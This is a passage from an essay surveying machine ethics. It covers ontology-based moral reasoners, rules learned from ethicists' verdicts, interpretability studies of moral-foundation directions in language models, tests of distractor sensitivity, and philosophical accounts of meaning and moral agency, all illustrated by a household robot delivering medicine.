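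The drawback is that the program treats missing information as false. If nobody has entered a patient's allergy, the program runs as if the patient has none. One of Berreby and colleagues' rules counts an event as good in relation to a right if the event involves a person and the program finds no record that it negates that right. An event whose harmful effects a programmer forgot to enter would therefore count as good. Designers have to decide for each feature which mistake would be worse, because a robot that wrongly assumes Ana still wants her medicine wastes a trip at most, while one that wrongly assumes she has no allergies could kill her.

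Berreby and colleagues also object to programs that attach moral labels directly to actions. In one earlier program, a rule forbids intentional killing, but the programmer has to specify separately whether each action amounts to intentional killing. The programmer has then done the moral reasoning, and the program only looks up the result. Their framework starts with a model of events and their causes that contains no ethics. It then works out which events are good or bad, and finally which actions are permissible.

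Much the same objection applies to ApplE. A person enters the fact that the prescription violated nonmaleficence, and the printed rule does not derive it from the addiction. Somebody has therefore decided most of the moral questions before the arithmetic begins. The rule combines those decisions consistently and leaves a record that others can inspect, which is useful but much less than recognising a wrong.

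### A moral grammar and a naval mission

*A Universal Moral Grammar (UMG) Ontology* (DeBellis, 2018) uses the same languages, OWL and SWRL, for a more theoretical purpose, which is to build a formal model of moral grammar. The biologist Marc Hauser had proposed that people are born with this grammar, a toolkit for building particular moral systems, much as Noam Chomsky proposed that they are born with a universal grammar for language. The model begins with agents who cause events, and events that cause states. An agent is a moral agent if it places value on some of them. A moral choice has at least two alternatives and at most one decision, and a moral system such as utilitarianism justifies the decision.

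DeBellis entered more than 40 scenarios from philosophy, psychology, anthropology and biology, and wrote rules for several moral systems. The rule for utilitarianism picks the alternative with the higher mean well-being. The rule for fairness picks the one with the smaller standard deviation, a measure of how widely well-being varies from person to person. DeBellis applies both to a choice between two economic policies:

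| | Maximise wealth | Minimise inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being of 95% of people | −1 | 4 |
| Well-being of the other 5% | 100 | 4 |
| Mean | 4.05 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 22.01 | 0 |

The utilitarian rule selects maximising wealth because the mean well-being is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 100 = 4.05, even though 95% of people end up with negative well-being. The fairness rule selects equality.

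Writing the rules out this exactly exposes their faults. DeBellis points out that "utilitarianism" could mean maximising either total or mean well-being, and rejects the total because a thousand miserable people might then be better than a hundred fulfilled ones. (The mean is also flawed, since removing happy people who are less happy than average would raise it.) The fairness rule would rank a society in which everyone's well-being is −10 above one in which most people are at 4 and a few are at 5, because the miserable society has no variation.

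This ontology represents alternatives, which ApplE's wrong-action rule leaves out. It does not choose among moral systems, so someone would have to tell the robot which system to use before it could get an answer. The utilitarian rule would also need figures for everyone's well-being, and it would count the promise only through its effects on those figures. Aijaz and colleagues complain that the ontology lacks the contextual detail that practical decisions need. That seems fair, though DeBellis was mainly trying to show that one model could represent many moral theories.

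DeBellis also claims that the model resolves Hume's problem of how to get from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. DeBellis's answer is that every ethical system needs at least one unproved axiom about what has value. Hume could have agreed with that, because it leaves the gap between *is* and *ought* in place and people still have to choose the axioms.

Military engineers have built an ontology that contains far less moral theory but can support stronger guarantees. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes missions for naval robots as networks of goals. Three kinds of transition lead out of a goal: one for success, one for irreparable failure, and one for discovering that continuing would break an ethical constraint. The ethical transition is separate because the right response to a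 constraint often differs from the right response to a failure. A robot whose engine has died might abort the mission, while a robot about to use lethal force might have to consult a human commander.

The relation canExecute links each vehicle to the goals it can complete, and canIdentify links it to the constraints whose imminent violation it can recognise. A reasoner can check a mission before launch and, according to Brutzman and colleagues, prove that no robot violates a constraint in any execution of the mission as modelled.

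Ana's robot might have the goals of collecting the medicine and then delivering it, with a constraint against leaving an injured person without help. When it met the stranger, the robot would follow the constraint transition to another goal, such as staying with the stranger and ringing Ana. The plan would give the right result, and a reasoner could verify before the robot left home that this transition existed.

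But the proof covers only what is in the model, which leaves out the meaning of each constraint, including the conditions that show a violation is imminent. Brutzman and colleagues describe these in text and diagrams instead. They assume that the robot can interpret its surroundings well enough to recognise a violation, and that the mission plan has already settled any conflict between ethical priorities. A robot could therefore have a provably ethical mission and still fail to recognise the stranger as a person. If the plan also had a constraint against breaking promises, people would have had to decide in advance which constraint took priority in a conflict.

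Brutzman and colleagues also report two practical problems with OWL. First, a formula meant to restrict the entries can add to them instead. If an engineer states that every promise is owed to some person but forgets to enter Ana for one promise, the reasoner infers that it is owed to an unnamed person instead of reporting an error. Second, OWL allows different names to refer to the same thing. If each promise may be owed to only one person, and somebody wrongly records one as owed to both Ana and her neighbour Maria, the reasoner may conclude that Ana and Maria are the same person. This is a serious moral error because promises are recorded to keep track of whom the robot owes.

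### Rules learned from ethicists' verdicts

In all these systems, people wrote both the features and the rules. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson kept the hand-chosen features but had a program learn the rules. Their best-known system, GenEth, develops ethical principles for a given domain through a dialogue with ethicists. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) explains the approach through a forerunner, a medical adviser called MedEthEx.

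MedEthEx dealt with dilemmas in which a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health care worker has recommended, and the worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The duties at stake are respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence. Each gets a whole number from −2, for a serious violation, to +2, for the greatest satisfaction, with 0 if the duty is neither satisfied nor violated. The Andersons gave the program several cases in which the right answer was clear, and it used inductive logic to search for a general rule that fit them. It learned that the worker should challenge the patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and there is either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

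One way to write this in symbols is to let A, N and B be the scores for autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence if the worker accepts the refusal, with A = 2 when the decision is fully autonomous:

A < 2 ∧ (N < 0 ∨ B = −2) → challenge the decision

Suppose a patient refuses an injection partly out of panic, so that A = 1. If the patient would miss only a small benefit, with N = 0 and B = −1, the worker should accept the refusal. If the patient would miss a large benefit, with B = −2, the worker should challenge it. The worker should also challenge the refusal if it would cause even slight harm, with N = −1. Susan Anderson notes that the rule agrees with Ross, who thought the duty not to harm was stronger than the duty to do good.

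This rule can do something that a sum like ApplE's cannot. Suppose a designer tried to replace it with fixed weights: a points for each step by which autonomy falls short of 2, n points for each step of harm, and a challenge whenever the total reaches some threshold t. Three cases with B = 0 are enough to rule this out:

- Autonomy is one step short and there is one step of harm. The learned rule challenges the decision, so a + n ≥ t.
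- Autonomy is two steps short and there is no harm. The rule accepts the decision, so 2a < t.
- The decision is fully autonomous and there are two steps of harm. The rule accepts it, so 2n < t.

Adding the last two inequalities and halving gives a + n < t, which contradicts the first. No choice of weights works, because harm counts towards a challenge only when the patient's autonomy is impaired. A program captured this condition in one line, although a particularist would recognise it as a reason that depends on its context.

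The program could learn from so few cases because people had made the problem small. Three duties with five possible scores each give only 5³ = 125 combinations, compared with more than a million in the earlier example of twenty yes-or-no features. Searching for a short rule narrows the possibilities further. People had already done the difficult part before the learning began, which was deciding that a frightened patient's refusal scores 1 for autonomy and −2 for beneficence. GenEth's 88% agreement with ethicists, which Arvan thought too low, is therefore weak evidence about whether a machine could find those scores by itself.

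The Andersons treat every duty as prima facie, in Ross's sense, and so reject any fixed ranking such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. They include a robot's duty to maintain itself so that it can carry out its other duties. Ana's robot should perhaps recharge before a routine errand, but not while the stranger is calling for help. A fixed ranking would put recharging either always above helping or always below it. If recharging always ranked below helping, the robot would eventually run out of power and be unable to help anyone.

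### Who chooses the features

Susan Anderson argues that applied ethicists who know the domain should generally oversee the learning of principles, because they have expertise that others lack. Anderson makes an exception for driverless cars and would ask the public what the cars should do when someone may die, then adopt the majority's view, probably separately for each society. This is because people might then accept the cars, which Anderson expects to kill fewer people than human drivers do. That is a good reason to consult the public, but it does not show that the majority's answers would be morally better than the ethicists'.

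Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos, who interviewed the Andersons, raised what they call the moral frame problem: a machine with finitely many principles may fail to recognise that a situation calls for ethical judgement. Susan Anderson replied that machines will work in particular domains with a limited number of relevant features. She added that a machine never needs to determine whether a situation is ethically significant, because some actions are always better than others, and the learned principle should govern all actions, however trivial. Michael Anderson pointed out that people also have finite capacities and make mistakes.

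I think the reply addresses when to apply ethics but not which facts to notice. A robot that checks every action against its duties to Ana is applying its principle all the time. If its designers gave it features only for delivering medicine, it will still walk past the stranger and receive an excellent score. Even a robot with a limited job can encounter events outside that job in the street on the way home. Aijaz and colleagues similarly concede that ApplE may miss a fact that would have changed the decision because the ontology did not include it. They do not readily expect this to happen, and they expect the first uses to be in areas where norms are well established and surprises carry less risk, which is a sensible restriction.

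Another approach takes verdicts from large collections of cases. Aijaz (2024), in *Bridging Ethics and AI*, collected 10,000 cases from Reddit forums and used a language model to help fill in the features from the ontology. To judge a new case, the program finds the most similar old ones. If prescribing an addictive painkiller was judged unethical in six of the ten closest cases, the program would reach a similar verdict and could cite those cases as its justification. This is a modern form of casuistry, the practice of resolving a hard case by comparing it with others.

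It also gives much of the authority to whoever supplied the verdicts in the collection. The program measures similarity partly by wording, which can mislead. Two accounts of the robot's evening might be identical except for Ana's call at five, which changes the verdict.

Ontologies may get more use as AI systems grow more complicated. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists ontology engineering, including goal formation and value alignment, as a future direction for teams of agents built on language models. Language models could remove much of the labour that has limited the use of ontologies, because they can read an ordinary description of what happened and propose the entries. An engineer could still inspect every class and rule, but whether the entry for the stranger was "severe" or "mild" would depend on what the language model had learned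 about suffering, which nobody wrote down.

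## Moral concepts found inside language models

A language model that calls the stranger's suffering "severe" arrives at that word through activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. For each token (a word or part of one), every layer of the network produces a list of a few thousand numbers, which later layers use to work out the next word. An engineer can't look up an entry for suffering in the model. But if the model distinguishes suffering from inconvenience, the difference must show up somewhere in those lists, and researchers have developed ways to look for it.

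### How researchers find a direction

The simplest method starts with two sets of sentences, such as descriptions of people hurting others and descriptions of people breaking rules of etiquette. Researchers run the model on each sentence, record the activations at one layer and average them within each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction that points from etiquette towards harm. They then scale it to length 1:

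v = (average for harm − average for etiquette) ÷ length of that difference

Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (5, 3) for harm sentences and (2, −1) for etiquette sentences. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives v = (0.6, 0.8). To score a new sentence with activations (4, 2), researchers multiply the matching numbers and add the results, which gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. The average harm sentence scores 5.4 and the average etiquette sentence 0.4, so the new sentence looks more like harm.

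Another method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that learns one weight for each number in the activations. Together, the weights form a direction. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used both methods on the same moral sentences and got directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles, so 0.7 means an angle of about 45 degrees. The two methods evidently find related but different directions.

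Both methods can find only the distinctions that researchers put into the labels. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, which learns to rebuild the first network's activations by adding up a few directions from a very large stock:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, usually called a feature, and each f is that feature's strength for the current token. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token. To learn what a feature responds to, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly.

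A direction that separates two sets of sentences may still have no effect on what the model writes. Steering tests for an effect by adding the direction to the activations while the model runs. In the example, adding 2v to (4, 2) gives (5.2, 3.6) and raises the harm score from 4 to 6. If the model's answers then shift as expected, the direction can affect the output. A careful experimenter also adds random directions of the same length, because any large enough change to the activations may alter the answers.

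### Five foundations in fourteen models

Most of this work sorts moral content using Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that human moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. The theory groups care, fairness and liberty as concerns that protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as concerns that bind people into communities.

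In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the first five foundations in 14 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and half were the same models trained further to follow instructions. For each foundation, the researchers used about 200 one-sentence scenarios, most of them written by a language model and checked by experts. In one, a teenager laughs loudly at someone fumbling with groceries. They computed the difference between the models' average activations for these scenarios and for scenarios in which someone breaks only a social convention.

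Scenarios like these are tidy and much alike, so the directions might have depended on their style. Yu and colleagues therefore tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In every base model, posts labelled with a foundation tended to score higher on its direction than non-moral posts did. The gap was real but modest, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. For authority, the clearest case, a randomly chosen authority post would outscore a randomly chosen non-moral one about 61% of the time in a typical base model, compared with 50% by chance. These figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best, so they are higher than a typical layer would give. In the smaller base Llama model, moral posts scored below non-moral ones in a third of the layers.

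Because the base models already show the separation, Yu and colleagues conclude that it comes from learning to predict text. Instruction training then changes it in ways that vary by model. This training widened the gap for care by 0.35 standard deviations in the smaller Llama model and narrowed the gaps for all five foundations in the smallest Qwen model.

Sparse autoencoders gave a more detailed picture of four of the models. In the instruction-trained Llama model, whose autoencoder has about 131,000 features and uses 64 at a time, some care-related features responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. GPT-5.1 named the features based on the texts that activated them, and human reviewers corrected about 8% of the names. Some of the remaining labels are implausible. One feature classed under authority responds to assistants and job titles containing the word "assistant",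 including "assistant professor". Another, classed under fairness, responds to discussions of how strong a study's evidence is.

In the steering tests, Yu and colleagues had the models answer a standard moral questionnaire with a five-point scale. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers rose or fell roughly in a straight line as the push grew. The sizes of the shifts are more informative than this count, because the researchers searched every layer for one where a straight line fitted well. The biggest push in the main experiments was a fifth of the typical length of the activations. The reported slopes imply that it would move the answers of the instruction-trained Mistral model by about half a point, those of the smaller instruction-trained Llama model by about 0.3, and those of the base Mistral model by less than 0.03. In the 11 models they checked, pushes of that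 size lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points, so the shifts probably do not come from damage to the model.

Yu and colleagues also pushed models from authority towards care and gave them a questionnaire about general values, such as benevolence and tradition. The answers moved in the predicted direction in 76% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. Answers to a question about political views moved as predicted in only 4 of 14 models.

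### Six probes and the angles between them

Reblitz-Richardson asked how the directions for different foundations relate. If a model represented only that a text was about morality, the directions would be nearly the same. If it represented each foundation entirely separately, the directions would be at right angles. An angle in between would suggest that the model distinguishes the foundations and also represents something they have in common.

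The main experiment used OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. For each of the six foundations, a set of sentence pairs matched moral sentences with neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each foundation on 32 pairs and tested it on eight more, nearly all of which it got right. The moral directions have something in common, since the average cosine similarity between two of them was about 0.26, an angle of 75 degrees. For six non-moral concepts, including tense and grammaticality, the same procedure gave an average of 0.013, almost exactly a right angle.

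The matched pairs matter because the choice of neutral sentences can by itself create similarity. When Reblitz-Richardson compared non-moral concepts with a single shared set of neutral sentences, their average similarity rose to 0.53, twice the figure for moral concepts. This weakens one of the paper's replications, in which Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the moral directions from 30 published scenarios and again found them similar. All six foundations shared one neutral set in that replication, which could have made the directions similar even if the foundations had nothing in common.

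It is also unclear whether the shared part is moral. Sentences about cruelty and betrayal are upsetting, unlike the neutral sentences they are paired with. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the directions might share only this emotional content, since none of the controls used a matching set of sentences that were emotional but not moral.

Thirty-two pairs is also very little data. Each probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers and learns them from 64 sentences, so many different directions would separate the sentences perfectly. Retraining on random resamples of the pairs gave fairly stable directions in the middle and later layers, but resampling cannot reveal a quirk shared by all the pairs. A comparison with the published scenarios is more worrying. In a larger OLMo model, the two directions for the same foundation, one from each source, had a similarity of only 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for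 different foundations within the original set, computed in the same way, had an average similarity of about 0.41. The original set's direction for care was therefore more like its directions for other foundations than like the direction for care from the published scenarios. There were only five published scenarios per foundation, which must explain some of this, and the exact angles deserve little weight.

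Ana's case sets one moral claim against another. Reblitz-Richardson also studied conflicts, using 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Probes distinguished the dilemmas from neutral sentences with an average accuracy of 94.2%, but each probe had only about four test examples, and the figure uses the best of 16 layers. A probe could also succeed without identifying the conflict or what the nurse should do.

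The more interesting result is about what the dilemma directions consist of. If the direction for a dilemma between care and authority were simply a mixture of the two foundations' directions, it would lie in the plane that contains them both. Reblitz-Richardson measured the share of each dilemma direction that lies in the plane, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Plane | Average share of the dilemma direction |
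|---|---|
| The dilemma's own two foundations | 0.118 |
| Two foundations not involved in the dilemma | 0.044 |
| Expected for a random direction | 0.001 |

A dilemma direction therefore partly reflects its two moral foundations, but about 88% of it lies outside the plane they span. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this remainder represents the conflict itself. Much of it may instead reflect style, since the dilemmas are short stories and the other moral sentences are plain statements. Another part of the paper supports this explanation. The two foundations contribute about equally to the part within the plane, which Reblitz-Richardson takes as a sign that the model represents both claims without settling between them. That would fit Ross's view that an outweighed duty still counts, but a text that merely mentioned suffering and rules could produce the same balance.

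### Whether models reproduce the human pattern

Neither paper found the two groups that Moral Foundations Theory predicts. In Reblitz-Richardson's models, foundations in the same group were hardly more alike than foundations in different groups. However, the statistical test could not have reached the usual significance threshold of one in twenty, whatever the result. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only 10 ways, so even if the predicted split had fitted best, that would happen by chance one time in ten. In the small OLMo-2 model, the predicted split never ranked above fourth at any layer, which is mild evidence against it.

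Yu and colleagues measured how well each model separated posts about one foundation from posts about another. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, as the theory predicts. But fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and sanctity was separate from the rest of the group the theory assigns it to in 12. Reblitz-Richardson also found loyalty and authority fairly close. However, care and sanctity fell into the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers, whereas Yu and colleagues found both relatively isolated. The two studies used different models, texts and measures, so it is hard to say which is right.

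A model that does not match the theory may still match people. Yu and colleagues note that the two groups do not appear consistently across human cultures either, and they warn against treating their distances as a test of the theory.

They are bolder in taking their results to support the view that morality consists of several distinct concerns, against a rival theory that it all comes down to harm. The method makes this conclusion rather easy to reach, because sorting sentences under five headings and computing a difference for each will produce five directions. Reblitz-Richardson instead let an algorithm group the activations of moral sentences without any labels, then compared its groups with the foundations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the best result was 0.032. Researchers can find the foundations by using labels, but the foundations are not the main way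 in which the activations of moral sentences differ.

### Information that a model has but hardly uses

These results bear on the dispute about whether evaluative concepts have a pattern that a machine could learn. A weighted sum of numbers, computed from text alone, sorts new sentences about care better than chance. At least the clear cases must therefore share something that a language model can pick up, even if nobody can define it. The test sentences included few cases as awkward as the forgotten party invitation.

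A model may not use a distinction that researchers can read from its activations. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied what 14 open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, use when they complete a sentence such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a few words, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. Other pairs differed in prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence. They then copied the output of one attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier words, from one phrase into the other and measured how much the answer changed.

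The attention heads that mattered for moral pairs mattered about as much for the other pairs. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the rest, was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an established test of moral judgement, removing ten of these heads reduced the difference between a model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten heads chosen at random.

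The models could still tell the standards apart. When Liga and colleagues prompted them to say what a phrase was "a matter of", their preferred answer matched the human annotators' 81 to 92% of the time. Removing the direction that carried this information weakened the moral judgement by only 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. The models seem to distinguish a wrong from a faux pas but make very little use of the distinction when they judge. This may not be a defect, since psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate mechanism for moral judgement. Liga and colleagues also found that the autoencoder features that seemed to detect moral content responded mostly to the word "morally", which is a good reason to be careful with names like *care feature*.

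Steering results come closer to showing that a model uses a direction, but they show only that intervening on the direction can change the output. Reblitz-Richardson reports that removing the direction for one moral foundation from a model affected text about that foundation more than text about the others, and calls this result preliminary because there was no comparison with random directions.

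Even a direction that a model does use may lead it astray in a new case. Suppose that a probe on the household robot's model detects promises perfectly, and that steering along the same direction makes the robot more punctual. Then Ana calls at five to say that she no longer needs the medicine. Neither experiment tells us whether the robot will stay at home. To find that out, someone has to give it the same promise with and without the call and see whether its behaviour changes. (Whether anything inside the model means *promise* in a moral sense is a separate dispute.)

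### Picking out the facts that matter

Most tests of moral judgement in language models help the model see which details matter morally. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that the author of a typical scenario has already left out irrelevant details, such as the weather and the furniture, and has chosen words like "steal" and "save" that signal what is at stake. A robot in the street would have to identify the relevant details itself.

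Researchers had six models and a group of lay people list the morally relevant features of 12 published scenarios, then asked other people to choose between the answers. Four of the models beat the lay people, and none did worse. GPT-4o did best and would win about 58% of comparisons. The researchers then used 12 new scenarios that avoided loaded words and buried the important facts among irrelevant ones. On these, three of the six models did worse than the lay people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's win rate fell from about 53% to about 41%.

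The irrelevant details may not have caused the reversal, because the new scenarios also could not have appeared in the models' training data. In both experiments, the researchers picked the best of several human answers for each scenario, which gave the human answers an advantage. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people in the second experiment, which might mean that philosophers are no better at noticing what matters, or that the lay judges could not recognize the better answers.

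Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested whether irrelevant stories change models' moral verdicts. They put a short story before a moral choice, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. A pleasant story might describe a picnic and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They tested three small open models and GPT-4.1. In the worst case, unpleasant stories lowered a small Llama model's probability of choosing the clearly better action by an average of 30 percentage points. Most of that drop came from adding any story, since unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones. The emotional tone mattered much more when the models judged other people's conduct. A small Gemma model was 53 points more likely to call an action wrong after an unpleasant story than after a neutral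 one.

People have this problem too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Still, nobody would want a nearby smell or noise to affect whether the robot helps the fallen stranger.

Newer models seem more consistent. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models released in 2026 or shortly before to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 scenarios, with and without distractions. The distractions included the stories that Shaw and colleagues used, irrelevant details and unrelated chat histories. They often changed the number of features listed, but the content stayed much the same. When the lists made with and without distractions were compared for similarity in meaning, the eight models' average scores ranged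 from 0.80 to 0.86, while lists for unrelated scenarios scored between 0.57 and 0.69.

This is compatible with the earlier findings. These models are more capable and could reason before answering, whereas Shaw and colleagues mostly measured the probability of an immediate choice. Listing features is also a different task from weighing them, so a model could list the same considerations after a foul smell and still reach a different verdict.

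The similarity measure could also miss an important omission, because it matches each feature to the closest one in the other list and averages the scores. Suppose a model lists five features of the robot's evening, then leaves out the promise to Ana after a distraction. If the other four features match at 0.86 and the closest match for the promise scores only 0.61, the average is (4 × 0.86 + 0.61) ÷ 5 = 0.81, which is within the eight models' range. Kilov and colleagues say that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient, because a model that gave the same vague list for everything would be perfectly stable.

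A grader who knows the case can catch errors that a similarity score misses. *MoReBench* (2025) uses criteria that people write for each case, such as whether a response identifies the key moral considerations, leaves out irrelevant ones, and identifies important defeaters. In Ana's case, the defeaters would include her call at five. Such criteria would catch a model that recommended delivering the medicine after she had cancelled it, but not a robot that gave the right answer and then set out to deliver the medicine anyway.

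## Whether a computational state can mean something moral

Suppose the household robot passes that kind of test by setting out when its promise to Ana stands and staying at home when she has cancelled. Some state in its network is active on the first kind of evening and inactive on the second. That state correlates with promises, but so might a state that detects the words "I will", or one that predicts where the robot will be at six. The correlation alone is therefore not enough for the state to mean that the robot made a promise.

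Many philosophers think correlation is not enough for meaning, and that a state must also be able to be wrong. An entry in the robot's records that reads "promised Ana her medicine" is false if nobody made that promise, whereas smoke, which usually accompanies fire, is not false when it comes from a theatre's smoke machine. A theory of what computer states mean therefore has to explain how they can be wrong.

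### Users, causes and roles

On the simplest theory, people supply the meaning. If an engineer decides that a 1 in a certain column stands for a promise, then it does, and the 1 is false when there was no promise. But the engineer could have decided that the same 1 stands for an unpaid bill, and the program would run the same way. The philosopher John Searle made a related point with his Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for exchanging Chinese characters. The replies make sense to Chinese speakers outside, but the person inside understands none of them. The theory also explains little about states that a network has learned by itself, because naming a direction in a model "care" does not make it mean care.

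Causal theories hold that a state is about whatever reliably activates it. Suppose the robot's promise state is also activated when someone makes the threat "I promise you'll regret this". A purely causal theory implies that the state means *promise or threat*, so the robot has made no mistake, even though it seems to have mistaken a threat for a promise. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan answered it by appealing to functions. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive, and a heart that cannot pump is defective. Similarly, if training preserved the robot's state because it helped the robot respond to promises, then the state's function is to indicate promises, and the robot makes an error when a threat activates it.

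Training often leaves the function unclear, though. If everyone in the training data kept their promises, a state that meant "likely to arrive at six" would have helped the model just as much as one that meant "owes it to Ana". When someone breaks a promise, only the second meaning applies, because that person is unlikely to arrive but still owes it to Ana. A model trained on many stories about broken promises and angry friends might need the second state to predict the anger.

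On a third kind of theory, a state gets its meaning from its role. The robot's state is about a promise if it appears when the robot gives its word, makes the robot more likely to go to Ana, disappears when she releases the robot, and leads to an apology if the robot doesn't go. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) describes the philosopher Robert Brandom's version, in which speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements in "the game of giving and asking for reasons". Promises fit this theory well, since promising means taking on a commitment that someone else may hold you to.

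Role theories also need an account of error. *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* (Seo and Thorson, 2022) takes one from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A child learns to continue the series 0, 2, 4, 6, 8. When asked to continue from 1000, she says 1000, 1004, 1008 and insists she is doing the same thing as before, because her rule was to add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that. Her earlier answers fit this rule too. She is wrong because the people who taught her the series do not continue it that way. Seo and Thorson therefore distinguish a falling rock, which is merely governed by rules, from a person, who follows a rule and can be corrected by others.

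Seo and Thorson thought that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was like the rock in this respect, because it had learned from a fixed body of text without taking part in a community. Later models receive human corrections during training, so the contrast is less sharp. They also worry that a community's ethics will change while the rules inside a machine stay the same, and that concern still applies to any model that stops learning after training.

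The role theory seems the most useful of the three for moral concepts, because a role can include everything that follows from owing Ana something, while no sensor detects that she is owed it. The theory also allows meaning to come in degrees. If the robot's state disappears when Ana releases the robot from its promise but never leads to an apology after a breach, the state has only part of the role of a promise.

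### Levels of abstraction

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this "mind-less morality", and it doesn't depend on what a system's internal states mean. Whether a system is a moral agent depends instead on the level of abstraction, which is the set of observables used to describe it. An observable is a variable with a definite range of values, such as how many minutes late a delivery is. At a given level, a system is an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. Morality is then a threshold on the observables. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it.

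Suppose a courier firm describes the robot by its location, its parcel and how late it is, and sets the threshold at ten minutes late. A robot that stops for the stranger then counts as evil, even though the description leaves out the stranger. If the firm adds an observable for injured people left without help, with its own threshold of zero, a robot that walks on also counts as evil, so the robot is evil whatever it does. The firm could get a better verdict by combining the observables under a single threshold that lets urgent need excuse a short delay.

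The method requires people to state which facts they are using, and it shows how a moral property can disappear from a description. It cannot determine which observables they should choose, because that depends on which features matter morally.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* objects that a user may see an autonomous agent where the designer sees a table of instructions that the agent cannot modify. The paper concludes that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. Floridi and Sanders could accept the point about responsibility, because they call an agent accountable for a harm if it is the source of the harm, and responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. This usage is coherent, but most people expect an accountable agent to be able to answer for what it did.

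### Reckoning and judgment

In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the computers reported five incoming missiles from the United States. His orders were to report any launch at once. Seo and Thorson recount that he doubted the alert could have passed 28 or 29 security checks so quickly, and that radar operators were not reporting a launch. He correctly reported a malfunction.

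The case fits the distinction between reckoning and judgment that the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith draws in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is calculation with representations, which computers do very well. Judgment requires a system to treat its representations as being about a world that may differ from them, and to be committed to getting that world right. Petrov used judgment when he decided that the missile warning, a product of the Soviet computers' reckoning, was wrong. Smith left open whether machines might one day have judgment, but did not think the AI of the time had it.

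Ana's robot could face a more ordinary version of this problem. It scans a parcel at her door and records the promise as kept, but the pharmacist has put her neighbour's tablets in the bag. A robot that only reckons would go home, while one with judgment would care whether Ana had her medicine, regardless of the record.

Part of judgment looks easy to program. Engineers already build systems that compare one sensor with another, which is roughly what Petrov did when he considered the radar reports. It is harder to build a system that notices an unforeseen reason for doubt, though the distinction doesn't show that this is impossible. The commitment is more puzzling, because a machine might check its records against the world thoroughly without caring about the result.

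### Values without feeling

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a machine without feelings cannot care. In philosophy a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity without pleasure and betray its friends without guilt. Véliz thinks that algorithms already resemble such creatures in some of their functions, and that neither are moral agents:

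1. Understanding what it means to hurt someone requires experience of pain.
2. A being without this understanding cannot act for moral reasons or be morally responsible.
3. There is not enough evidence to suppose that algorithms feel anything.
4. So we should not regard algorithms as moral agents.

In one of Véliz's examples, a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. A human helper would see the person's aching arms as a reason to help, but Véliz says the situation is only an instruction to the robot. A machine's values would be "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight.

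This argument is against machines having understanding and responsibility. It doesn't rule out representation, because a weighted list does represent values in some sense. Véliz makes a similar point about psychopaths, who can report what other people consider wrong without feeling any conviction about it.

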